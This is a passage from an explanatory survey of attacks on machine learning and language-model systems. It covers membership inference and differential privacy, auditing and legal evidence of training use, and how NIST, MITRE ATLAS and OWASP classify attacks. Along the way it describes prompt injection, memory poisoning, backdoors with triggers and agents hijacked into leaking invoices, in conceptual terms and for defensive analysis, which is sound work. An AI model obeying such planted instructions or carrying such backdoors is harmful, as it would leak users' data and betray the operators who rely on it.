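Researchers usually summarise the performance of attacks on language models by the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Some early papers reported an AUC of around 0.8, but they used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. An attack can separate those groups by using references to recent events. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues found performance barely above chance on models of up to 12 billion parameters when they drew both groups from the same collection.

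That could mean that the attacks were weak or that the models leaked little about their training data. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters so that they could use LiRA, which normally requires too much computation. When they trained each model for one pass over a typical amount of text for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Training on the same data repeatedly made the attack more effective. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

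Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of individual documents more directly. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training recipe and data for its model OLMo 2 1B. Banaei and colleagues repeated a late stage of that training, covering 50 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order except for some documents they swapped in. They chose these at random, one from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The institute's own model, trained without the swapped-in documents, served as the baseline.

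They compared the two models on documents that the new one had seen once and found an AUC of 0.767. But at an FPR of 1%, the attack identified only 3.8% of members. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be non-members. No real attacker has such a perfect comparison model, and attacks without a comparison model identified at most 1.6% of members.

Some documents are much easier to detect. With a threshold set specifically for posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the attack detected 52% of them. It detected 79% of scientific papers that appeared eight times in the training data, although this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. After further training to turn the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, so this training did little to hide membership.

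Models fine-tuned on a small private dataset are more exposed to membership inference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reached an AUC of 0.870 when the fine-tuning set had 10,000 records and 0.724 when it had 250,000. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand patient files therefore faces a greater risk than a developer that trains once on much of the web.

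An attacker can infer membership much more easily for a whole collection, by combining many pieces of weak evidence. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 pairs were enough to detect training on the included documents 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

### A patient and a web page

Suppose a hospital trains a model only on scans of patients with a rare disease, and an insurer has one patient's scan from an unrelated examination. If a membership inference attack shows the insurer that the scan was in the training data, the insurer learns the patient's diagnosis. The harm comes from linking the scan to the training data, since the insurer already had the scan itself.

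Researchers had this kind of case in mind from the start. Vassilev and colleagues trace the attack to work by Homer and colleagues on genomic data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested models from commercial machine learning services on data that included hospital discharge records.

Suppose a developer keeps its training data secret, and a competitor finds out that the data included a public web page about bridge design. The page names nobody, so no individual suffers a privacy harm, but the developer has lost a secret. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes membership inference as a way for competitors to learn how a developer trained a model and possibly replicate it.

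Membership inference can breach privacy, confidentiality, both or neither. Confidentiality concerns information that its holder restricts, while privacy concerns the person the information is about, whoever holds it.

| Case | New information | Confidentiality | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan in a hospital's secret dataset | the patient has the disease | breached | breached |
| Public page in a developer's secret dataset | the developer used the page | breached | not breached |
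| Public page in a published dataset | nothing that the attacker couldn't look up | not breached | not breached |

The fourth combination, a breach of privacy alone, would occur if the hospital published its list of patients. The hospital would no longer be restricting the information, but the patients would still be harmed. Nobody would need membership inference to find them, though. The attack is useful only when someone has kept the answer from the attacker, so a useful attack usually breaches confidentiality, and it also breaches privacy if the answer reveals something about a person.

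Jebreel and colleagues doubt that the privacy harm is common. They argue that an attacker can be sure of learning someone's hidden characteristics only if the training data covers the whole population, such as everyone in a country. Otherwise, the attacker's description might also fit someone outside the data. But if the data covers everyone, membership is already known. They reviewed well-known attacks on classifiers and concluded that these attacks are weak privacy threats under realistic conditions.

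Their argument works well against an attacker who knows only a person's age and postcode. It is less convincing if the attacker has a scan or a genome, which matches only one person. They also accept that revealing membership in a sensitive dataset, such as one from an addiction programme, can itself violate privacy. Their demand for 95% precision suits an attacker who needs certainty, but an insurer might raise someone's premium on a 50% suspicion, which would harm both the patients it identifies correctly and the healthy people it misidentifies.

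A "non-member" result can also be misleading. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly edited text may keep the sensitive information without matching the original. If a developer trained a model on a paraphrase of a patient's file, "non-member" is the correct answer for the original file, but the model may still have learned the diagnosis.

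### NIST's single heading

The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies both membership inference and model extraction as privacy compromises. They chose "privacy" over "confidentiality" because the machine learning field already uses it for both kinds of attack. They add in a footnote that "privacy violation" here means the loss of confidential information about a model, which may or may not lead to privacy violations for individuals.

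Using one heading for both kinds of attack is practical. A researcher who searches the literature for "privacy attacks" will find both, and both typically involve querying a trained model to learn something its owner has not released. The heading also lets someone classify an attack without deciding whom it harmed.

Vassilev and colleagues then divide the heading into data privacy attacks and model privacy attacks. The division depends on which part of the system the information describes, not on whether the attack harms people or developers. Finding out that a developer used the page about bridge design is a data privacy attack because it reveals something about the training data, even though only the developer is harmed.

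They use "data confidentiality" more narrowly, to mean keeping data secret during training. Hospitals that use cryptography to hide their records from each other protect confidentiality in this sense, but the finished model may still reveal information about their patients.

### What differential privacy protects

If one heading covered one kind of harm, the same defence might be expected to work for everything under it. Differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit any single record's effect on a model, shows that it doesn't. A training procedure *A* is differentially private if, for any two training sets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one record, and any set *Y* of possible models,

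Pr[*A*(*S*) ∈ *Y*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*A*(*S*′) ∈ *Y*] + *δ*

The number *ε* is the privacy budget, and *δ* is a small allowance for accidental leaks. Yeom and colleagues use the stricter version in which *δ* is 0.

A limit on membership inference follows almost immediately. Let *S* be a training set that contains the patient's scan, and let *S*′ have another record in its place. Let *Y* be all the models that would lead the insurer to answer "member" for the scan. The probability on the left is then the insurer's TPR, and the one on the right is the FPR, so

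TPR ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · FPR + *δ*

If *ε* is 1, *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> is about 2.72. With a *δ* of 0.00001, the limits are:

| FPR | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.72% |
| 10% | 27.2% |

An insurer that wrongly accuses at most one in every thousand non-members can identify fewer than three in every thousand members, whatever attack it uses. If 10% of the candidates are members and *δ* is negligible, at most 23% of its accusations can be correct.

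The formula is less useful at high FPRs. At 50%, it gives a limit of 136%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" instead gives a limit of about 82%. Yeom and colleagues proved a simpler bound on the attacker's advantage, *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1, but for *ε* = 1 this is 1.72, and the advantage can never exceed 1. A bound on average performance can therefore be useless to a patient even when the same guarantee strictly limits confident accusations.

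These limits also disappear quickly as *ε* grows. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US census used an *ε* of 19.61, which makes *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> about 330 million. The guarantee then doesn't rule out an attack that finds every member with an FPR of one in 330 million, though such an attack may not exist.

Vassilev and colleagues say that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. If the lender in the extraction example trained its model with differential privacy, this would protect the borrowers and slightly change the model's three parameters, but an attacker could still learn those secret parameters with three queries.

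It also does little to hide which sources a developer used. The guarantee weakens as the number of records grows, so for a group of *k* records, *ε* becomes *kε* when *δ* is 0. With an *ε* of 1 for each page, the limit for 13 pages from one website uses *e*<sup>13</sup>, or about 440,000, which makes the limit useless at any FPR that matters. A setting that protects one patient with one scan may therefore not hide the use of a whole website, or protect a patient who contributed 13 scans unless the hospital counts everything from one patient as a single record.

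The noise added for protection also makes models less accurate. Jebreel and colleagues object that developers accept this loss to stop attacks that rarely work. Developers can instead monitor the risk without adding noise. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data, which a developer can calculate without running an attack. But this check wouldn't reliably reveal the malicious training program with the secret key, since that program leaks membership with hardly any overfitting.

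### When the attacker is an auditor

People also run membership tests for legitimate reasons. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes an owner who tests a model before releasing it from an outsider who claims that a certain record was in a model's training data. The owner's test produces no unauthorised result, so it isn't an attack in Howard and Longstaff's sense. The outsider's test is harder to classify. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her book may have a good reason to test the model, but the developer has not agreed to reveal its training data. A successful test would expose information the developer kept secret and may give the novelist evidence of copyright infringement.

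Auditors and claimants worry about different errors. An auditor wants to avoid missing a leak, so a weak attack that finds nothing offers little reassurance. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attacks can establish a lower bound on how much a model leaks, while differential privacy sets an upper bound. A claimant has to show that the test rarely flags data the developer didn't train on.

### Can a membership test prove training use?

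Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that claimants can't show this for ordinary text and a large commercial model. To calculate the false positive rate, the novelist would need to know how the model would have behaved without her book. She would have to retrain the model without it, perhaps many times, and she has neither the training data nor the money.

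Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by testing the model on text it can't have seen, such as novels published after its training. But later novels differ in style and subject, so a difference in the model's loss might have nothing to do with membership. Comparing the published book with unpublished drafts has a similar problem, because the final version is usually more polished and its publication changes what other people write.

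Zhang and colleagues illustrate this last problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would have included reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

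Banaei and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. Training their model on scientific papers made it better at predicting other, held-out scientific papers. This effect was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of including a particular paper. Someone comparing the model with another could easily mistake the improvement for proof that a held-out paper was in the training data.

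Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how a developer could use false positives in court. After an investigator presents a successful membership test to a jury, the developer could discredit that evidence by showing that the same test often classifies similar records as members when they were not in the training data.

One reply is to test a collection instead of a single work. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs, but they chose the documents by coin flip before training and had an ideal model for comparison. If they had used the last public version of the model from before that training stage instead, they would have needed 87. They warn that their result doesn't let someone prove membership with just any 13 documents. The result narrows Zhang and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it, because a claimant with an existing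 book lacks the comparison that the coin flips provided.

Zhang and colleagues themselves propose three kinds of evidence that could work:

- A publisher can hide a random code, or canary, in a page before putting it online. If there were 1,000 equally likely codes and the model finds the published one more probable than the other 999, the chance of this happening by accident is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if the code ranks among the top *k* of *N*, the FPR is at most *k*/*N*. The code must not affect what anyone else writes.
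- An author can watermark text by subtly favouring certain words according to a secret key, then look for the same preference in the model's output.
- A claimant can get the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage, which is very unlikely unless the model saw it in training.

Canaries and watermarks help only authors who added them in advance. Getting a model to reproduce a passage works for existing books, but it misses many that were in the training data. In one of Hayes and colleagues' tests, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest were in the training data. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that a developer didn't use a book.

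A membership test that falls short of proof might still help a claimant persuade a court to order the developer to disclose its training data, which would show directly whether the disputed data was included. A less certain estimate of the test's false positive rate might be acceptable for that purpose, provided that the claimant explains the uncertainty.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

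Membership tests also have a role in European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, so developers have a strong interest in showing that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on whether such models are anonymous on 17 December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator.

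The EDPB's opinion rejects a blanket exemption for models trained on personal data, which "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). The EDPB asks regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it, either directly from the model or through queries. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* describes this likelihood as "insignificant". In a presentation on the opinion, the EDPB (2025) listed membership inference among the attacks that a model should resist, along with attempts to reconstruct training data or make the model repeat it.

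This standard concerns privacy, not the developer's secrets. A model could qualify as anonymous even if a competitor could tell that its developer had used the page about bridge design. A model trained on patients' files would not become anonymous if the developer published the whole training set, even though the developer would then have no secret left to protect.

The standard also makes the choice of test important. A developer might run only the loss threshold, find no members at an FPR of 0.1%, and present this as evidence of anonymity. Carlini and colleagues also found no members when they ran the loss threshold on their image classifier at that FPR, but LiRA identified members of the classifier's training data at the same FPR.

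## How do published frameworks file these attacks, and do people applying them agree?

Published frameworks differ in how they classify attacks on AI systems that fit several categories, such as backdoors, planted memories and copied models. NIST lists an attack under every goal it can serve. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, records the purpose of each step of an attack separately from the method. OWASP ranks risks and allows them to overlap. Literature reviews assign each attack either one class or every label that fits. These approaches suit different uses, and there is little evidence on whether two people applying the same one would classify an attack the same way.

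### NIST repeats its entries

The NIST taxonomy opens with an index that gives each type of attack an identifier. Vassilev and colleagues draw attackers' goals as separate circles, but the index lists some attacks more than once. Its 36 entries, 16 for predictive systems and 20 for generative ones, share 23 identifiers. Prompt injection appears most often, as NISTAML.018 under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse.

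The repetition helps readers who are responsible for only one property, since someone who protects privacy can read the privacy list alone and still find prompt injection. But the identifier doesn't show the attacker's goal and can be misleading. The heading for availability is NISTAML.01, so a database that sorted incidents by the first two digits would count an injection that gets a chatbot to give forbidden advice as an availability attack.

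Model poisoning has the opposite problem, with one name and three identifiers: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply chain attacks. Each identifier does show the heading, but anyone counting cases of model poisoning has to add up three codes and check that no case is recorded under more than one.

The index lists supply chain attacks alongside attackers' goals, but "supply chain" describes the route by which something malicious reaches the victim, and an attacker could use that route for any goal. If a company downloads a language model that a stranger has backdoored, the case fits both model poisoning (.051), under supply chain attacks, and backdoor poisoning (.023), which the generative half of the index lists under both integrity and privacy. These labels don't conflict, because supply chain is a route while integrity and privacy are goals.

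Vassilev and colleagues have a practical reason for the extra heading for supply-chain attacks. AI systems inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software supply chains and add new ones by using third-party models and data, so a company that vets its suppliers needs a list of the attacks that could arrive through them. A separate column for the route of each attack would serve that company equally well without changing how the taxonomy classifies attackers' goals.

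The index also has gaps. Energy-latency attacks and model extraction have entries only in the predictive half, although Vassilev and colleagues discuss extraction from generative models in their text. A reader has to use indirect prompt injection to file a decoy problem that makes a chatbot reason for longer. The nearest generative entry for the theft of a language model's last layer is data extraction.

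### MITRE records each step

The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting into a system, staying there or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it. Because an incident can have many steps, an investigator can record several techniques without deciding which one matters most, as Microsoft did with the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

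A backdoor fits at least two of MITRE's tactics. AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker prepares an attack on a particular model, includes poisoning that model. Persistence, in which the attacker keeps a foothold, includes leaving behind poisoned training data or altered models. Both describe the road sign network with the Post-it trigger, and an investigator can record the backdoor even if nobody ever uses it. If someone later uses the trigger and a car fails to stop, that is a further step under Impact.

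MITRE files model extraction, membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data under one technique, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, because in each case the attacker gets private information out by querying a model. This grouping resembles NIST's single privacy heading, but MITRE gives two reasons for concern, privacy for training data and theft of intellectual property for the model.

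Under MITRE's general definition of Exfiltration, attackers may steal data for its value or to prepare later operations. A company that wants a cheap copy of a model and a fraudster who wants to study one can therefore get the same entry for the copying, with a separate entry for the fraudster's next step. But the categories still overlap, because AI Attack Staging includes training a proxy for the target model, such as the substitute that Papernot and colleagues used against a digit classifier. That substitute also fits under Exfiltration, so choosing between the two categories requires knowing its purpose.

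MITRE files attacks on speed and cost under its Impact tactic. It defines the tactic by disrupted availability and compromised integrity, without mentioning money, but includes a technique called Cost Harvesting for running up a victim's bills.

Machine learning researchers use "evasion" for both malware altered to get past a detector and stickers on a stop sign, so the name of MITRE's Defense Evasion could mislead readers who know that literature. It covers the malware but not the stickers, because MITRE uses the term to mean avoiding detection by security software that uses AI.

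ATLAS is poorly suited to counting attacks, because longer incidents and more careful investigations produce more entries. It also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project. An old record may lack a technique because MITRE had not yet added it, so every record should include the ATLAS release number.

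### OWASP ranks risks

OWASP (2026) published its current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. The order below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| Risk | Position in 2026 | Number in 2025 | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | a method of attack |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | an effect |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | a weakness in design |
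| Supply chain | 4 | 3 | a route |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 | a method of attack |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 | an effect |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | an effect |
| Hidden context exposure | 8 | 7 | an effect |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 | a weak component |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 | a weakness in design |

A single incident can fall under several entries. When a malicious email gets an agent to send invoices to a stranger, prompt injection is the cause, the agent's freedom to send mail without asking is excessive agency, and the leak is sensitive information disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* accordingly describes prompt injection as a vector.

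The categories in OWASP's list overlap, but OWASP wrote it to help developers decide what to fix. Each of the three entries suggests a different way to handle the invoices: screen incoming text, require approval before the agent sends anything, or limit what the agent can read. OWASP also maps its risks to NIST and ATLAS for readers who need a finer classification.

OWASP's categories don't always match other frameworks' categories of the same name. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* includes tampering with embedding data, so it covers the false passages in PoisonedRAG. NIST defines poisoning more narrowly and excludes them. The passages could also go under OWASP's category for vector and embedding weaknesses.

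The risk numbers can also cause confusion because only the first two risks kept their places in 2026. "LLM04" in an incident report means data and model poisoning if it refers to the 2025 list, but the fourth risk on the 2026 list is supply chain. Including the risk's name or the list's year avoids this ambiguity.

The table below compares the three frameworks. The OWASP column gives the closest entries.

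| Attack | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | integrity, and privacy in generative systems; supply chain if it comes in a downloaded model | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | data and model poisoning, supply chain |
| Instruction planted in memory | availability, integrity or privacy, as indirect prompt injection | one technique for the injection, another for the memory | prompt injection |
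| Raising the cost of a model | availability | Impact | unbounded consumption |
| Model extraction | privacy | Exfiltration, or AI Attack Staging for a proxy | none by that name |
| Membership inference | privacy | Exfiltration | sensitive information disclosure |

### One class or every label?

Truong-Le and colleagues tried to give each attack on AI agents a single label. They screened 186 sources, kept 98, and identified 284 separate attacks in them. Two descriptions counted as different attacks if they differed in mechanism, in the part of the system under attack, or in another aspect of the process, such as how the attacker gets access or what activates the attack. Differences in goal, victim model or wording alone did not count.

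Each attack then received one class, according to its decisive mechanism:

| Class | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Tools and the interfaces that connect agents to them | 70 |
| Prompt injection and hijacked actions | 57 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 |
| Poisoned memory and retrieval | 34 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 |
| Backdoors | 19 |
| Systems of several agents | 18 |
| Manipulated goals and plans | 11 |

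These figures count what researchers have described, so they don't show how often attackers use each method.

Truong-Le and colleagues keep everything else about an attack in separate fields, including where the attacker's change enters the system and what activates it. They give counts for nine combinations:

| Insertion | Activation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a tool | the agent selects or calls the tool | 33 |
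| External content, such as a web page | the agent processes it immediately | 28 |
| Skill file or package | the agent runs or builds the code | 22 |
| Output of a tool | the agent processes it immediately | 18 |
| Message from another agent | the attack spreads between agents | 16 |
| Prompt or other context | the agent processes it immediately | 14 |
| Model weights, adapter or template | a trigger appears | 13 |
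| Skill file or package | someone installs, loads or updates it | 11 |
| Memory | the agent retrieves the entry | 10 |

In six of the nine combinations, something has to happen between insertion and activation, so a test of a single exchange with the agent could miss the attack. The two rows for skill files also differ in when the attack activates, which the class alone doesn't specify. If a malicious skill acts on installation, the operator has to check it before installing it, but if it acts only when its code runs, isolating that code can still limit the damage.

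Some of the patterns follow from the definitions. All 19 backdoors activate when a trigger appears, because an attack without a trigger would not have been classed as a backdoor. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. The link between memory attacks and later recall, which holds in 31 of 34 cases, follows less directly from the definitions.

AgentPoison plants false driving records and retrieves them with a trigger. It needs both the records and the trigger, so the rule of classifying an attack by its decisive mechanism doesn't settle its class. Truong-Le and colleagues put it under poisoned memory and retrieval. They explain why it isn't ordinary prompt injection, but not why it isn't a backdoor, which is what its inventors call it. Their backdoor class isn't limited to altered models, since they note that backdoors can also be in an agent's tools, skills or workflows.

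Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review that now covers 272 studies of prompt security, instead give each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. They have separate taxonomies for attack methods, defences and the model weaknesses that attacks exploit. For example, one study's attack, which plants a trigger by poisoning human feedback, appears among the methods as backdoor insertion, which is what the attacker did to the model, and among the weaknesses as conditional compliance, which means that the model misbehaves only under certain conditions.

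Multiple labels make comparisons between categories harder to interpret, because a method with three labels affects three averages. Even one method can change the result of a comparison. Hong and colleagues found that, on models they ran locally, attacks using a language model to search for better prompts seemed to have an advantage, but this reversed when they left out one method, GPTFUZZER.

### How often two coders agreed

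Truong-Le and colleagues had two people code the sources independently before a resolver settled the differences. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251. Of the 367 different records this produced, only 164 were shared. Both coders had given a class to 159 of the shared records, and they chose the same class for 125 of those (78.62%).

The coders therefore recorded the same attack and gave it the same class in 125 of 367 cases, about a third. This understates their agreement on substance, since one coder may have split an attack that the other recorded whole. But anyone counting attacks has to decide where one ends and the next begins, and the 78.62% doesn't measure agreement on that decision.

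Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa, or κ, adjusts for it:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned classes at random while using each class as often as they actually did. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. For the attack classes κ was 0.75, which implies a *p*<sub>e</sub> of about 14%. The coders' agreement was therefore three quarters of the way from 14% to 100%.

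| Field | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Class of attack | 78.62% | 0.75 |
| Whether a safeguard was proposed, evaluated or both | 72.56% | 0.55 |
| Type of safeguard | 69.09% | 0.41 |
| What the safeguard protects | 40.91% | 0.37 |
| Whether a source has evidence of an attack | 88.78% | 0.28 |
| Role of the paper | 67.35% | 0.26 |
| Whether a source has evidence about a safeguard | 82.65% | 0.24 |

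A low κ can have different causes. The coders agreed on 98.98% of sources about whether the work had an empirical part, yet κ was close to 0. Suppose one coder answered "yes" for all 98 sources and the other for 97. They agree on 97 of 98, but that is also the agreement expected by chance, so *p*<sub>o</sub> equals *p*<sub>e</sub> and κ is exactly 0. The sources were too alike to test the category, so the low κ doesn't show that the coders were careless. The same effect probably explains part of the low κ for evidence of an attack. It can't explain the result for what a safeguard protects, where the coders disagreed more often than they agreed.

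Truong-Le and colleagues don't report how well their two coders agreed on insertion, activation or the attacker's objective. The counts in their table of combinations come from the adjudicated data, and another pair of coders might have produced different counts.

One of the disagreements was about a backdoor that takes effect when an agent uses a tool. The first coder put it in the class for tools, because the bad behaviour appears there, and the second put it with backdoors. The resolver chose backdoors, under a rule that attacks are classified by the cause of the compromise, not by where it appears. Both coders had understood the attack, but as with the xterm flaw, the answer depended on a rule about which description to classify by.

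### Vague categories or poor labels?

Low agreement may mean that categories overlap or that someone applied good categories badly. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the OWASP list with public records of real incidents, and their analysis contains evidence of both problems. Lambros and Wilson help lead the OWASP project, but the analysis isn't an official OWASP document. It uses the 2025 numbers.

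The study collected 7,714 reports and labelled 6,639, of which 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a collection of AI harms and controversies. The 20 categories were OWASP's ten existing risks, six new candidates, and four narrower risks that OWASP had folded into existing entries. Three language models read each report and voted on a category. A human reviewer then checked samples to estimate what share of the incidents under each label belonged there (the label's precision).

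| Category | Precision | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% | clearly separate from its neighbours |
| Supply chain | 93% | clearly separate from its neighbours |
| Cross-modal safety bypass | 44% | overlaps with two other categories |
| Compositional fine-tuning alignment subversion | 33% | only one case checked |
| Hidden context exposure | 31% | many incidents also involve prompt injection |
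| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% | the models confuse it with poisoning |

The four low figures have different explanations. Lambros and Wilson regard vector and embedding weaknesses as distinct from poisoning, so they attribute the low figure for that category mainly to a labelling problem. The definitions may also be at fault, because OWASP includes embedding data in its definition of poisoning. Hidden context exposure often has two correct labels, because attackers read a system's hidden instructions in order to write a better injection. Even a good labeller who can choose only one label has to leave out the other. The 33% is based on one case, with a plausible range from 3% to 78%, so it is almost no evidence about the category.

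According to Lambros and Wilson, neither models nor people can reliably tell three categories apart: misinformation (false or misleading output), weaponized LLM abuse (using AI as a weapon) and cross-modal safety bypass (attacks that work through images, video or audio). A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits all three.

Lambros and Wilson call this genuine ambiguity in the taxonomy, but each definition is fairly clear by itself. The definitions overlap because one describes an effect, one a purpose and one a medium, and better wording wouldn't make the video fit only one. One test would be to ask reviewers three yes-or-no questions about each incident instead of making them choose one category. If the reviewers then agreed, the problem would be the forced choice.

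Other errors clearly come from the labelling. One classifier in the study never answered "out of scope", although about 38% of the 1,200 incidents the reviewer examined fit none of the categories. Another model recognised about half of the out-of-scope cases.

The reviewer's labels are less reliable than an answer key should be. One person judged all 1,200 incidents twice, before and after seeing the models' votes. The first judgement differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, and the final one in 553 cases, or 46%. The reviewer therefore switched to the models' answer in at least about 350 incidents. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, but some may reflect the models' influence. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high disagreement rates to ambiguous categories. With only one reviewer, they can't measure whether two people would have disagreed, and they name this as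 the study's central limitation.

In a smaller comparison, Lambros and Wilson classified 46 incidents from a separate OWASP collection on AI agents and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments.

Lambros and Wilson report a κ of 0.20 between two rankings, one from a survey of about 29 practitioners and one from the incidents, so it doesn't measure whether people file the same incident the same way. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance. Prompt injection, for example, ranks first in the survey but twelfth in the incidents. Lambros and Wilson suggest that working defences keep successful attacks out of the record.

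Poor labels can still rank categories usefully. The automatic labels put the categories in a similar order to the reviewer's labels, with a correlation of 0.918 (1 means the same order). Many errors can cancel out in the totals or be too small to change which category is larger, but an accurate ranking doesn't help someone who has to respond to a mislabelled incident.

Lambros and Wilson also couldn't use the incident data to rank three of the risks most relevant to attacks that straddle categories: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. They couldn't estimate how many cases of each their method had missed, so they placed these risks in their combined ranking using only the practitioners' votes.

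### Counting attacks and choosing protections

Single labels are best for counting, because each attack appears once and the shares add up to 100%. Suppose a company has ten incidents. In five, an email makes an agent do something harmful once. In three, the agent also saves the email's instruction and repeats the harm later. In the other two, someone plants a false fact in the agent's memory. If the company uses its memory label only for attacks that could not work at all without stored text, it counts eight prompt injections and two memory attacks.

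The same counts could mislead the person who buys protections. Half of the incidents left something in memory that someone has to find and delete, but only a fifth are counted as memory attacks when each incident gets a single label. Recording every label gives eight prompt injections and five memory attacks, which is a better guide to what the company needs. But these figures add up to 13, so anyone who totals them will overstate the number of incidents.

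A company can record every label that applies to an attack and mark one as primary. It can then count attacks by their primary label and use all the labels to choose protections. This takes more work, and the rule for choosing the primary label has to stay the same from year to year, or a change in the rule will look like a change in the attacks.

Truong-Le and colleagues similarly use one class per attack for their totals but link safeguards to individual attacks, since a safeguard that works against one attack in a class may fail against another. They found 660 links, an average of 2.3 per attack. Researchers had tested 278 of them and found strong protection in only 32. Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 14 repair a compromised system and 2 help an organisation recover afterwards, so a company with planted text in its agent's memory has few published methods for cleaning it up.

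## Which axes give each attack one agreed place?

A company that records several labels for each attack still has to choose which axes to use, and two tests can guide that choice. An axis passes the agreement test if two careful people who know the same facts would give an attack the same value on it. It passes the defence test if one defence works against attacks that share a value. An axis that fails the agreement test produces unreliable counts, and one that fails the defence test does little to help anyone protect a system.

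### Six attacks on seven axes

In the table below, a settled cell has one value that people who know the definitions should agree on. A cell marked "multiple" has several values, because versions of the attack differ or because one attack has several effects. In a disputed cell, published definitions give the same attack different values. The marks are judgements based on documented cases, and people filling in the table separately might disagree on some of them.

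| Attack | Single stage | Insertion point | Activation condition | Property violated | Party harmed | Capability required | Attacker's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Disputed: training to some researchers, both stages to others | Multiple: data, parameters, code or compiler | Settled: the trigger appears | Disputed: gibberish after a trigger counts as integrity or availability | Multiple: users, owners or bystanders | Multiple: depends on the insertion point | Multiple: whatever the hidden behaviour can achieve |
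| Poisoned memory | Settled: deployment, unless someone later trains on the memory | Multiple: an email, a link, a query or the store itself | Settled: the agent recalls the entry | Multiple: leaked invoices or false answers | Multiple: the user or other users | Multiple: sending an email, using the agent or editing the store | Multiple: theft, deception or advertising |
| Data-leaking poisoning | Disputed: the attacker changes training but collects the data later | Multiple: training data or a published model | Multiple: the attacker's query or someone's fine-tuning | Disputed: privacy alone, or integrity too | Multiple: people in the data and its owner | Multiple: adding data or publishing a model | Settled: learning private data, by definition |
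| Sponge example | Settled: deployment, because the model is finished | Multiple: a query, a web page or a sign | Settled: the model processes the input | Disputed: a higher bill without delay may not be lost availability | Multiple: users who wait, owners who pay | Multiple: sending a query or editing a page | Multiple: an outage, a higher bill or a late action |
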